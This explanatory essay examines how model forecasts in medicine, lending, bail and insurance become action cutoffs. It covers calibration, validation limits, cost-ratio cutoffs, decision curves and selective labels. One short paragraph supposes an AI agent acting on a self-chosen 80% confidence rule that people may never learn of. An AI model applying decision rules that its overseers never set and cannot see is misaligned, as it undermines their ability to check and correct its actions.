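# When an AI model's forecast becomes an operational cutoff for action

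## Forecasts, cutoffs and what validation covers

Hospitals, insurers, parole boards and lenders use statistical models to estimate, for example, how many days of care a patient will need, how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, or how much a borrower will earn. Such an estimate is a *forecast*. Often the organisation also picks a fixed value of the forecast at which its action changes, so that a lender, for instance, gives loans only to applicants on one side of that value. The fixed value is a *cutoff*, which much of the literature calls a "threshold" or "cut point".

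In 2019 an algorithm estimated that an 85-year-old Wisconsin woman with a shattered shoulder would be ready to leave her nursing home in 16.6 days. On day 17 her insurer stopped paying, although her medical notes showed that she could not dress herself or push a walker without help. Casey Ross and Bob Herman (2023) reported the case for the health news outlet STAT, in a series that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces.

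Evidence about the quality of the 16.6-day estimate does not settle whether payment should stop after 16.6 days.

### Durations, probabilities and amounts

Most forecasts that organisations act on are durations, probabilities or amounts. Each describes a spread of possible outcomes, even when the decision-maker sees only one number.

Ten imaginary patients look identical to a model because they have the same diagnosis, age and living situation. They need 8, 10, 11, 12, 13, 15, 17, 20, 26 and 38 days of care. The mean is 17 days. The median, with half of the outcomes below it, is 14. The median is one example of a *quantile*, the value below which a given share of outcomes fall. The 90% quantile here lies somewhere between 26 and 38 days. A forecast of "17 days" is a *point forecast*, a single number that summarises the whole list. It is the correct mean, but an insurer that stops paying on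 day 17 cuts off three of the ten patients too early, one of them by 21 days. Experts in mathematical modelling raised this objection to the nursing-home algorithm when Ross and Herman consulted them. They said its forecast rests on an average, so patients sicker than average could lose their cover too soon.

A forecast of a 30% chance of reoffending covers both possible outcomes, with a 70% chance that the person does not reoffend. That information is lost when someone groups the probabilities into *risk levels*, named bands such as low, moderate and high. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, object that this treats everyone in a band as if they had the same risk, while two people with nearly the same risk can fall into different bands and get different care. In their example, about 30 of every 100 women with a 30% forecast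 risk of cancer have a malignancy, yet all 100 are labelled "low risk" if the cutoff is above 30%.

Forecasts of amounts, like forecasts of durations, can have a very wide spread. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), a paper on what conclusions a model's test scores can support, cites one of the better results in forecasting people's lives, a score of 0.53 for the logarithm of hourly wages among people in their 40s. On that scale, 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than guessing the average for everybody. A score of 0.53 means that the model removes 53% of the squared error, so its typical error is only about 31% smaller than it would be from guessing the average. Total income was even harder to forecast. No model trained on the same records could remove all of the remaining error. Researchers interviewed 40 families from a large American study in which such forecasts had done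 badly. One teenager's school grades were better than forecast because she had a strong network of people outside her immediate family, which the survey had never recorded. Other outcomes depended on events that happened after the survey.

### Calibration and discrimination

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 loan applicants a 10% chance of default and 20 of them default, it is well calibrated at that level. If 40 default, the observed default rate is double the stated risk.

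*Discrimination* concerns only the order of the forecasts, meaning whether the people who go on to default had higher forecasts than the people who repay. The usual measure is the *AUC* ("area under the receiver operating characteristic curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

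Five invented borrowers show how far the two properties can come apart. The lender declines anyone whose forecast chance of default is above 30%.

| Borrower | Defaults? | Forecast | Decision | Forecast halved | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 80% | decline | 40% | decline |
| B | no | 50% | decline | 25% | lend |
| C | yes | 40% | decline | 20% | lend |
| D | no | 20% | lend | 10% | lend |
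| E | no | 10% | lend | 5% | lend |

Pairing each of the two defaulters with each of the three repayers gives six pairs. The defaulter has the higher forecast in five of them (the exception is C against B), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Halving every forecast leaves each pair in the same order, so the AUC stays at 0.83, but the lender now declines one applicant instead of three. Halving does change calibration. The original forecasts add up to two expected defaults, which is the actual number, and the halved ones add up to one.

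*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a more extreme example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 in a study of 894 women. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but even the estimate for a woman almost certain to have cancer would fall below any sensible cutoff for advanced surgery.

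Models in actual use differ in this way. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of two cardiovascular risk models on 2 million British patients. Their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.771 and 0.776. A health service choosing by AUC would have taken the worse model, because the one with the higher AUC overestimated risk. At the traditional cutoff of 20%, that model would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the other model.

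A well-calibrated model that can't distinguish borrowers who will default from those who won't is no better. If a model gave all five borrowers a 40% chance of default, it would match the observed rate exactly but have an AUC of 0.5, and a lender with a 30% cutoff would reject all five.

### What a validation study establishes

*Validation* means testing a model on cases that were not used to build it, for a stated outcome, population and use. The test is internal when these cases come from the same population as the ones used to build the model, and external when they come from another place, period or setting. Either kind of test measures the model's performance only under the conditions tested.

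The outcome recorded in the data is not always the one that matters for the decision. NaviHealth, the company behind the nursing-home algorithm, based its projected discharge dates on the care that similar patients in its database had received, according to Ross and Herman. Such a database would record a 15-day stay for a patient who went home on day 15 because the money ran out, even if he or she needed more care. A model could therefore forecast lengths of stay accurately and still be wrong about how long patients take to recover.

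A model's performance can vary widely between populations. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), by Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, gives several examples. Across 104 models of cardiovascular disease, the median AUC was 0.76 in the developers' data and 0.64 in outside data. Researchers checked one model of COVID-19 deaths in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries and found that a new hospital could expect anything from about a quarter of the deaths forecast to nearly double the number. Another model, which looked for hip fractures in X-rays, owed much of its apparent skill to equipment and other circumstances. Its AUC fell from 0.78 to 0.52 when researchers compared patients who were alike in age, symptoms, scanner, urgency of the order and other respects.

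A model's forecasts can become less accurate over time without a decline in its AUC. EuroSCORE forecasts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. At the start of a study covering Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011, its average forecast was 5.6% and actual mortality was 4.1%. By the end, the average forecast had risen to 7.6% and mortality had fallen to 2.8%, but the AUC showed no systematic decline. A hospital that had fixed a cutoff in 2001 and checked only the AUC would have flagged more patients over time even as their actual risk fell. Van Calster and colleagues conclude that a single external validation is a snapshot and that nobody should call a model "validated" without qualification.

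A claim that a model is valid also has to specify the model's use. This principle is long established in educational testing. Under *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the joint rulebook of three American professional bodies (AERA, APA and NCME), testers must validate an interpretation of a score for a proposed use, and a new use needs its own evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) similarly states that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it, and recommends considering further analysis before a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose.

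### What validation leaves untested

Even if a model meets all these criteria, an organisation that wants to act on its forecasts still lacks evidence about the action, its effect, and where the cutoff should be.

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data*, lay out the steps between a forecast and a result in medicine. The model produces a probability, and software recommends treatment if that probability is at or above a cutoff. A clinician then follows the recommendation or departs from it (an *override*). The hospital carries out the clinician's decision, or fails to because it has no bed or the patient refuses, and the outcome follows. The same model with the same cutoff can therefore help patients in one hospital and harm them in another. An evaluator learns little even from the override rate, since doctors who overrule the model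 for 10% of patients may be doing so among the sickest or among the healthiest. An evaluation should compare two quantities that calibration and AUC do not provide: the expected outcome under a fully specified way of using the model, written V(g), and the expected outcome under care without it, V(g₀).

Tests of that difference are rare, even for well-known tools. Sachs, Sjölander and Gabriel (2019), in *Aim for clinical utility, not just predictive accuracy*, discuss Oncotype DX, a 21-gene score that doctors use to decide which breast-cancer patients need chemotherapy on top of hormone treatment. One trial showed that the benefit of chemotherapy varied with the score. Another randomised patients with middling scores and found that they did no worse on hormone treatment alone. But as of 2019 no trial had assigned some patients to the score-based rule and others to the existing standard, chemotherapy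 for everyone, and compared their outcomes.

Continued accuracy after launch does not prove much either. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that a model which is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it does not lead to better treatment decisions. If acting on the forecasts had prevented any of the bad outcomes, the forecasts should have become too high.

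Wynants and colleagues argue that the cutoff is not part of the model. With a cutoff of 6%, ADNEX catches 98% of cancers in their data and wrongly flags 39% of the women without cancer; with a cutoff of 50%, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 10%. Choosing between them requires judging how bad a missed cancer is compared with a needless operation, and the data do not contain that judgement. They say researchers often set cutoffs ad hoc or let a statistical formula pick one. A cutoff picked by formula may mean very little. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* (2014), which reviewed published cutoffs for heart patients, found that the "optimal" value was often just an indirect way of reporting the middle of the group under study.

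Testing bodies have asked for more than this. NCME's *Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods* (2025) quotes earlier professional standards under which test-makers should document their reasons for each cut score, report the measurement error near it, and estimate how many people would be classified the same way if they took the test twice. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* adopts a broader check from the same tradition, which a model with an excellent validation record can still fail completely. Under this check, a decision rule should reflect the value of the action for the intended goal, be fair across the relevant groups, and have no worse side effects on the wider system than the alternatives.

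### How a forecast hardens into a cutoff

Few developers set out to build a cutoff, but Sachs and colleagues observe that informal decision rules develop around forecasts even where nobody intended them. These rules become firm in several ways, and how that happens determines who can see the cutoff and who can change it.

A law can make a forecast a cutoff, for instance by barring parole for prisoners with a certain risk level. That cutoff is public, and only legislators can change it. A staff target can create a less visible one. NaviHealth set a goal for 2023 of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the forecast days, according to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained. The company maintained in public that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage. Both statements can be true of the written policy, but the forecast is still a cutoff for an employee whose job depends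 on meeting the target.

Software can also apply the cutoff by default. A lender's system might reject every applicant with a credit score below 620 unless an employee intervenes, and the employee may not know who chose 620 or why. Sometimes a supplier chose it. The Federal Reserve guidance notes that outside products may include parameter values as well as whole models, and that the bank may never receive the underlying code, data or methodology.

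The newest way for a forecast to become a cutoff is through *AI agents*, systems that choose and take actions themselves to carry out a task over many steps. An agent repairing a database might estimate an 85% chance that its fix will work and go ahead because it treats anything above 80% as good enough. No legislator, manager or supplier picked the 80%, and people may never learn that the rule existed unless the agent records its reasoning. The bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance because they considered it too new and fast-changing.

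### Why organisations want cutoffs

It is still reasonable to want a cutoff, because some decisions leave no time for anything else. Wynants and colleagues prefer continuous risks in most settings, but they accept that emergency medicine and triage need risk groups with an action attached to each.

Human judgement is also less consistent than its defenders tend to assume. In a study cited by Van Calster and colleagues, seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all seven agreed on only 52. A model had marked half of those images as positive, so they were probably harder to read than a normal day's X-rays. Still, patients can fairly object if their diagnosis depends on which doctor is on shift. With a fixed cutoff, two people with the same score get the same answer, and an official who dislikes one of them has less room to act on that dislike.

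A cutoff treats equal scores alike, but the information behind those scores may not be collected consistently. In a study of 40 clinicians who assessed women with ovarian tumours, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from roughly zero to 20% across clinicians, partly because some asked more thoroughly than others. If a model uses that answer as an input, whether a patient falls above or below the cutoff depends in part on who took her history.

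The best argument for a cutoff may be that outsiders can check it. An unwritten habit of reading scores varies from person to person and can't be tested in a trial. Researchers can compare a written rule with existing practice in a randomised trial, as Sachs and colleagues propose, and an auditor can recompute every decision. The people who use a written rule can also admit that it is arbitrary. According to *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?*, giving a scarce treatment to the higher-risk half of patients may be quite reasonable, so long as doctors say openly that the cutoff is the midpoint of an earlier study and don't present it as a fact of physiology.

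## Decision theory on where a cutoff should sit

In decision theory, the consequences of being wrong determine the cutoff. The simplest case is a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to perform advanced surgery on a woman whose ovarian tumour may be malignant.

### Yes-or-no actions

A surgeon can make two mistakes here. Operating on a woman whose tumour is benign is a *false positive*, and failing to operate on a woman whose tumour is malignant is a *false negative*. Call their costs C_FP and C_FN, each measured against the right decision for the same woman. If the probability of malignancy is p, operating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP and holding back has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Operating is the better choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

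p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The right-hand side is the cutoff. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, credit a 1975 medical paper by Pauker and Kassirer with deriving it first. The cutoff depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary invasive procedure, so the cutoff is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

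The forecast doesn't have to be exact, as long as it falls on the same side of the cutoff as the true risk. With a 20% cutoff, forecasting 60% for a woman whose true risk is 90% does no harm. Forecasting 18% when the true risk is 22% leads to the wrong decision but does little harm, because the two options are nearly equally good when the risk is close to the cutoff.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the trade-off a cutoff implies. Of every 20 women with a 5% risk, one on average has cancer and 19 do not. A surgeon who operates at 5% therefore accepts up to 19 false positives for each true positive (a woman with cancer who gets the operation). Van Calster and colleagues give figures of up to nine false positives per true positive at a 10% cutoff, and up to three for every two true positives at 40%. These are upper limits because most women above the cutoff have a risk well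 above it.

The same calculation can expose a cutoff that nobody has justified. American guidelines recommend preventive treatment for women whose forecast five-year risk of breast cancer is above about 1.7%. That cutoff makes sense if failing to treat a woman who will develop cancer is about 58 times as bad as treating one who won't. Dominitz and Manski found no explanation for the figure in the guidelines' documentation. They also think it odd that the cutoff is the same for women of all ages and states of health, since both can affect the harm of a mistake. By contrast, advice on colorectal cancer screening implies a higher cutoff for people aged 76 to 85 than for younger adults, and in effect no screening after 85, when the harms probably outweigh any benefit.

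Software developers often use 50%, the cutoff that follows from the formula when both mistakes are equally bad. In medicine they rarely are.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, turned the cost ratio into a way of comparing models. Their measure, *net benefit*, is the number of true positives (TP) minus a weighted number of false positives (FP), divided by the number of people, n. With a cutoff of t:

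net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

The weight t/(1 − t) equals C_FP/C_FN. At a cutoff of 10% it is 1/9, so nine needless treatments cancel out the benefit of one useful treatment. A *decision curve* plots the model's net benefit across a range of reasonable cutoffs, alongside the net benefit of treating everybody and of treating nobody, two policies that need no model. Treating nobody always has a net benefit of zero.

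In an invented group of 1,000 patients, 100 have a disease. A yes-or-no test flags 80 of them and 180 of the 900 healthy patients, for an AUC of 0.80. The table gives the net benefit of each policy for the whole group, in units of one correctly treated patient.

| Cutoff implied by the costs | Weight of a false positive | Treat those flagged | Treat everybody | Treat nobody | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
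| 2% | 1/49 | 76 | 82 | 0 | treat everybody |
| 10% | 1/9 | 60 | 0 | 0 | use the test |
| 40% | 2/3 | −40 | −500 | 0 | treat nobody |

The AUC is the same in every row, so a doctor can't use it to choose a policy. The ROC curve, from which the AUC is calculated, doesn't determine the choice either. It plots the share of sick people flagged against the share of healthy people flagged at every possible cutoff. Dominitz and Manski object that a doctor needs the reverse, the probability that a particular patient is sick given what is known about her. The curve does show the available trade-offs, but picking a point on it amounts to picking a cutoff.

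Some researchers choose the cutoff that maximises sensitivity (the share of sick people flagged) plus specificity (the share of healthy people not flagged). Van Calster and colleagues reject this method because it treats the two rates as equally important, whatever the disease or treatment. The method also implies that the best cutoff equals the share of people who have the disease, which does not depend on how harmful it is to miss a sick person or flag a healthy one.

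Decision curves can reverse a judgment based on AUC. In a later paper also called *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe two models that forecast whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer in men with a raised blood marker. One had an AUC of 0.67 but was somewhat miscalibrated, and the other had an AUC of 0.61. Below a cutoff of about 30%, neither had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy. Few men would want to wait until their risk of cancer reached 30% before having a biopsy, so neither model was much use.

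Researchers disagree about how certain a gain in net benefit must be before doctors act on it. Vickers and colleagues construct a study of 600 men in which, at a 10% cutoff, using a model has a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for biopsying everyone. The difference is equivalent to sparing nine men in every 100 a biopsy without missing any more cancers, but it narrowly misses conventional statistical significance. Vickers and colleagues would still use the model, because a doctor has to decide today and should take the option with the higher expected value. Insisting on significance could require studies of many thousands of patients, or even millions when comparing two models at low cutoffs. Cruz and Korthauer (2023), in *Bayesian Decision Curve Analysis with bayesDCA*, leave room for more caution, since replacing an established practice too early can impose costs that nobody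 can recover. Both positions are consistent with decision theory. A hospital that would have to retrain its staff to adopt a model, and again to abandon it, has a reason to wait that a doctor choosing for one patient does not.

### Durations

A forecast of how long someone will need care requires a different calculation, because the size of the error matters as well as its direction. Suppose that when a patient enters a nursing home, an insurer must set the last day it will pay for. Let c_early be the loss from each day of care that the patient needs but doesn't get, and c_late the loss from each day paid for after the need has ended.

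Each additional day can be treated as a yes-or-no decision. Paying for it is worthwhile as long as the probability that the patient will still need care is greater than c_late/(c_early + c_late), which is the earlier formula with new labels. That probability falls as the stay gets longer. The insurer should therefore stop on the day by which the following share of similar patients will have finished needing care:

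c_early / (c_early + c_late)

The best cutoff is a quantile of the forecast, and which quantile depends on how harmful it is to set the cutoff too high compared with too low. If the two errors are equally harmful, the best cutoff is the median.

There is no particular reason to use the mean under these losses. Manski (2021) notes in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* that the mean is the best single forecast when the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best when the penalty grows in proportion to the error. Manski adds that researchers usually choose these penalties out of tradition and convenience, not because they match the losses in an actual decision. A developer who trains a model to minimise squared error has in effect chosen the mean, perhaps without considering the loss from a day of missed care.

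Suppose that the lengths of stay needed by similar patients follow a lognormal distribution, which is common for durations with a long tail of slow recoveries. The median is 17 days, so half of the patients need longer than that. Sigma, which sets the spread, is 0.5, so the mean is 17 × exp(0.5²/2), or 19.3 days, and about 40% of patients need longer than the mean. If ending a stay a day too early is four times as bad as ending it a day too late, the cutoff should sit at the 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, quantile, which is 17 × exp(0.5 × 0.84), or about 26 days.

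The next table compares the three cutoffs. The averages are across all patients, and the cost is in units of one unneeded day.

| Payment stops on day | Patients cut off too early | Average days of care missed | Average unneeded days paid for | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (median) | 50% | 4.82 | 2.56 | 21.8 |
| 19.3 (mean) | 40% | 3.80 | 3.80 | 19.0 |
| 25.9 (80% quantile) | 20% | 1.88 | 8.51 | 16.0 |

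All three cutoffs come from the same forecast. Moving the cutoff from the median to the 80% quantile lowers the average cost by more than a quarter, even though the insurer pays for more than three times as many unneeded days.

The rule assumes that every missed day is equally bad. That is doubtful if patients cope well after leaving one day early but fall at home after leaving ten days early. When each additional missed day does more harm than the last, the best cutoff is later than the 80% quantile.

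The rule also assumes that the insurer must choose the date at the start and learns nothing afterwards. In practice, nurses can see on day 17 whether the patient can dress and walk. In this example, patients who still need care on day 17 will need another 9.6 days on average. An insurer that stops paying on the date fixed at admission ignores what the nurses can see.

### One cutoff for people with different costs

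Organisations usually apply the same cutoff to everyone, although the harm of a mistake varies from person to person. The economists Dominitz and Manski study the consequences in a paper first posted in December 2025. They call the joint choice of a model and its cutoffs the *prediction-threshold problem*.

They judge each choice by its *regret*, the welfare lost compared with the choice someone would make if they knew the true probabilities. In their main case, a doctor chooses between watching a patient and giving an aggressive treatment that neutralises the disease but has side effects. A healthy, untreated patient has a welfare of 1, a sick, untreated patient has 0, and a treated patient has a value U between the two. The best cutoff for treatment is a disease risk of 1 − U. If the doctor makes the wrong choice, the regret is the distance between the patient's true risk and that cutoff.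 *Maximum regret* is the average loss across the population in the worst situation the doctor considers possible.

The first result is that maximum regret is zero for any values of U, given unlimited data, a correct model and the right cutoff for each kind of patient. A statistician can therefore build the model without knowing U, and a doctor or patient can choose the cutoff later.

This separation no longer holds if everybody has the same cutoff. Suppose there are two equally large groups. Treatment has mild side effects in the first group, where U is 0.9 and the best cutoff is 10%. It has severe side effects in the second, where U is 0.1 and the best cutoff is 90%. Treating everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, without using forecasts, has a maximum regret of 0.1. Using perfectly correct forecasts with a shared cutoff of 50% has a maximum regret of 0.4. The shared cutoff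 is worse because it ignores the difference in side effects, which in this example matters more than the difference in risk.

Most models are not perfectly correct, and Dominitz and Manski studied those numerically. They set up four groups with best cutoffs of 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%, and searched 194,481 combinations of true risks for the one that produced the most regret. Ignoring the data gave a maximum regret of 0.20. Logistic regression, a standard method in medical research, gave 0.43 with the best shared cutoff and 0.23 with the four separate cutoffs. When they assumed that risk never falls from one group to the next, the logistic regression figures dropped to 0.14 and 0.04.

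Maximum regret is a pessimistic standard, so a doctor with good reason to rule out the worst cases can expect better results than these. The algebra for the two groups is harder to dismiss, because the forecasts were perfect and the shared cutoff alone caused the loss.

In the paper, welfare depends on whether the patient is ill, which is uncertain, but the proofs assume that the doctor knows how good or bad each outcome would be. Dominitz and Manski also formulate the problem for cases where the doctor must estimate welfare as well as risk, but they do not solve it.

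### Forecasting an outcome and forecasting an effect

The cost-ratio formula also assumes that the action helps everyone who would otherwise have the bad outcome, and helps them equally. A forecast of the outcome contains no information about whether that is true.

A cutoff on risk ranks patients correctly when the benefit of treatment rises with risk, as it does when a drug removes a quarter of everyone's risk. Trials are needed to establish whether a drug's benefit follows this pattern. When it doesn't, a cutoff can select the wrong patients. In a hypothetical example, one patient has a 40% risk of a heart attack without treatment and another has a 20% risk. Treatment would lower the first patient's risk to 38% and the second's to 8%. A hospital with a 30% cutoff would treat only the first patient, reducing the expected number of heart attacks by 0.02. Treating only the second would reduce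 it by 0.12.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) give an example from education in *Against Predictive Optimization*. A model may correctly forecast that a student will drop out, but tutoring won't help if the student is leaving to move to another city. A student at lower risk who is failing a course might benefit a great deal.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015), in *Prediction Policy Problems*, describe when this gap can be ignored. They contrast an official who is considering a rain dance during a drought with one who is deciding whether to take an umbrella to work. The first needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The second needs only a forecast, since umbrellas have no effect on the weather. If X is the action, Y the outcome and π the payoff, the value of doing a little more of X has two parts:

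dπ/dX = ∂π/∂X + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X)

The first part is the direct payoff of the action, which depends on the outcome, as the value of an umbrella depends on whether it rains. Estimating it requires a forecast of Y. The second part is the payoff from changing the outcome, and estimating that requires evidence about cause and effect. This part is zero for an umbrella, which doesn't affect the rain, but it is the only payoff a rain dance could have. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that problems like the umbrella are common in public policy and that economists have neglected them. Their examples include detaining arrested people before trial, choosing which restaurants to inspect and judging whether borrowers are creditworthy.

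### The dispute over predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues think such problems are rare. They use the term *predictive optimization* for systems in which machine learning forecasts an outcome for a person and an organisation uses the forecast to decide how to treat that person. They collected 47 possible examples from 387 articles, reports and web pages, and studied eight influential ones, including COMPAS, which scores defendants before trial, and Upstart, which scores loan applicants.

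Wang and colleagues raise seven objections to systems that use forecasts to make decisions about people. Good forecasts may not lead to good decisions, the recorded outcome may not be the one that matters, and the training data may not match the people being scored. Social outcomes are hard to forecast at all. Error rates differ between groups in ways that no technical fix removes, people can't effectively contest a decision, and some will game the inputs. Wang and colleagues conclude that any such system is illegitimate by default unless its developer can answer these objections. In the abstract of the 2024 journal version, they restate the thesis as a claim that such systems fail on their own terms.

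One of their cases shows what can happen when a cutoff is used in a new place. The Public Safety Assessment, another pre-trial tool, draws on 1.5 million cases from about 300 American jurisdictions. In some of the places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those data. Courts there detained too many people because the cutoffs represented lower risks than they were supposed to.

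Wang and colleagues found at least partial evidence for all seven objections in each of the eight cases. Some of that evidence is indirect. For Velogica, a tool that scores life-insurance applicants, the evidence for all seven comes from closely related systems or from the researchers' own analysis. They chose the eight cases for their impact on people's lives, so the results do not show how often predictive optimization fails in general.

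The main example in *Prediction Policy Problems*, by Kleinberg and colleagues, is hip and knee replacement. Recovery takes months, so an operation is futile if the patient dies soon afterwards. They used 3,305 variables from the records of Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, to forecast which patients would die between one and 12 months after surgery. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period, compared with 24% of the tenth with the highest forecast risk. Giving those patients' operations to eligible people at lower risk would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year, but it would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would have lived.

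Wang and colleagues reply that the plan would wrongly deny surgery to nearly four people for every futile operation it avoided. They also object that the model forecasts death rather than the benefit of surgery. Patients recover at different speeds and suffer different complications, and some would accept a high risk of dying within the year for a chance of walking without pain.

The ratio of four to one doesn't show that the plan is wrong, since anyone who uses a cutoff of 20% also accepts up to four false positives for each true positive. It also leaves out the roughly 49,000 lower-risk people who would receive the operations instead. The ratio depends heavily on the cutoff. If the plan took operations from only the riskiest 1% of patients, it would postpone about 1.5 useful operations for each futile one avoided, and if it took them from the riskiest 30%, about eight. Wang and colleagues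 accept that their objection is weaker in the 1% version. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the payoffs as known and do not say which of these ratios is acceptable.

Kleinberg and colleagues checked whether the patients at highest risk also stood to benefit most. They looked at records of visits for joint pain, physical therapy and injections, and found no significant difference by forecast risk. These records are rough indicators of need, and they don't measure how much risk a patient would accept.

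The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Wang and colleagues say they found no case in which an organisation could identify the *best* intervention without studying causes. For example, text-message reminders get more defendants to court, but reminders will never be an output of a model built to decide whom to detain. Kleinberg and colleagues take the available action as given and ask who should receive it. A judge who can only detain or release might make better choices with a forecast, even if the county would do better still by sending reminders.

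The defenders have since offered evidence that forecasts can improve decisions of this narrower kind. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, found that following an algorithm's forecasts could reduce every category of crime while lowering the share of Black and Hispanic people in jail. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) calculated the social return on algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and found large benefits at no net cost to the government in all four. They recommend more research and careful evaluation, and do not take their results to mean that governments should necessarily expand these programmes.

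The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The bail researchers themselves wrote that "good predictors do not necessarily improve decisions", which Dominitz and Manski quote with approval. All four critics also co-wrote *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) with a larger group of researchers. The two sides still disagree mainly about who must prove what. The critics' demand that developers justify a system before using it is most persuasive for burdens such as detention, where a mistake is severe and the person can't go elsewhere. The critics accept that it matters much less when a travel agency decides whom to send holiday offers.

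The critics propose alternatives that also use cutoffs. They praise the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, which prioritized people by age, occupation and medical condition instead of an individual risk score. An age limit is a crude cutoff, but people could understand it, argue about it in public and work out when their turn would come.

### Who sets the costs

Every formula above requires someone to specify how bad each outcome is. Van Calster and colleagues report that when clinicians from several countries were asked what cutoffs were reasonable for advanced ovarian surgery, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A 5% cutoff implies that a missed cancer is 19 times as bad as a needless operation, and a 40% cutoff implies that it is 1.5 times as bad. The clinicians may weigh the same outcomes differently, and their health systems may have different resources.

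Leaving out a drawback of treatment also affects the cutoff. Sachs and colleagues work through a rule for choosing between a single drug and a stronger combination for Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the gut. For simplicity, they score the rule only by the share of patients who need major surgery within five years. If the combination reduces that share even slightly in every group, the best-scoring rule is to give it to everyone. In the example, experts rule this out for low-risk patients, which brings back a drawback that the score omitted.

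Economists can estimate some of these costs by asking people to choose between hypothetical states of health. But these surveys don't determine whose answers should count, or how to weigh a patient's pain against an insurer's money. Wang and colleagues argue that nobody can decide how many false positives are acceptable without input from the people affected. They also warn that government agencies often leave this decision to a supplier without realizing it.

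In the nursing-home example, stopping too early mostly harms the patient, while stopping too late mostly costs the insurer. An insurer that considers mainly its own spending might count a missed day of care as a quarter as bad as an unneeded one. With the same forecast and formula, its best cutoff would be the 20% quantile, and payment would stop after about 11 days instead of 26.

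## How acting on a forecast changes the data behind it

An insurer that stops paying for nursing-home care on day 11 can't learn from its own records how many patients needed 26 days. Formulas for the best cutoff take the forecast as given, but organisations often refit their models to records of people they have already applied the cutoff to. Those decisions leave some outcomes missing and change others. People near the cutoff also have a reason to alter their scores.

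### Outcomes that nobody sees

A lender that rejects an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. Records with this gap have *selective labels*, meaning past decisions determine which outcomes anyone observes. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would miss his hearing only if the judge releases him.

Let X be the information about an applicant that the lender's model uses, Y be default (1) or repayment (0), and A be approval (1) or rejection (0). The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance of default among all applicants with those characteristics. It has records of Y only for approved applicants, so it can estimate only P(Y = 1 | X, A = 1).

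*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard conditions. If approval depends only on X, the applicant data the model uses, the outcomes are *missing at random*. The probability of default at a given X is then the same for approved borrowers as for all applicants, provided the lender approves somebody with that X. If loan officers also reject people for reasons outside the model, such as a court judgment, the outcomes are *missing not at random*, and approved borrowers may be safer than rejected applicants with the same X.

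A strict cutoff removes the loan officers' discretion, but it also means that the lender approves nobody on the wrong side of the cutoff. Statisticians often correct a lopsided sample by giving more weight to the people in it who resemble those left out, but here the sample contains no such people. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025) make this point in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* about hospitals that offer extra help to every patient who scores above 10 on an index of readmission risk. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova also argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections often fail even when decision-makers used no hidden information.

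A lender sees repayment outcomes only for the applicants it approves. It therefore finds out about borrowers it should have rejected, because they default, but not about applicants it should have approved. If its cutoff is too strict, the repayment records won't show it.

Kozodoi and colleagues could study how applicants who would normally be rejected repay loans because Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 loan applications in Spain at random. Of those borrowers, 66% defaulted, meaning they fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of the 39,579 approved in the normal way. Selection can't explain the whole difference. Even if all 18,047 rejected applicants had defaulted, the default rate across accepted and rejected applicants would have been 58%, so the random sample must also have differed in some other way, perhaps because the loans came from another period.

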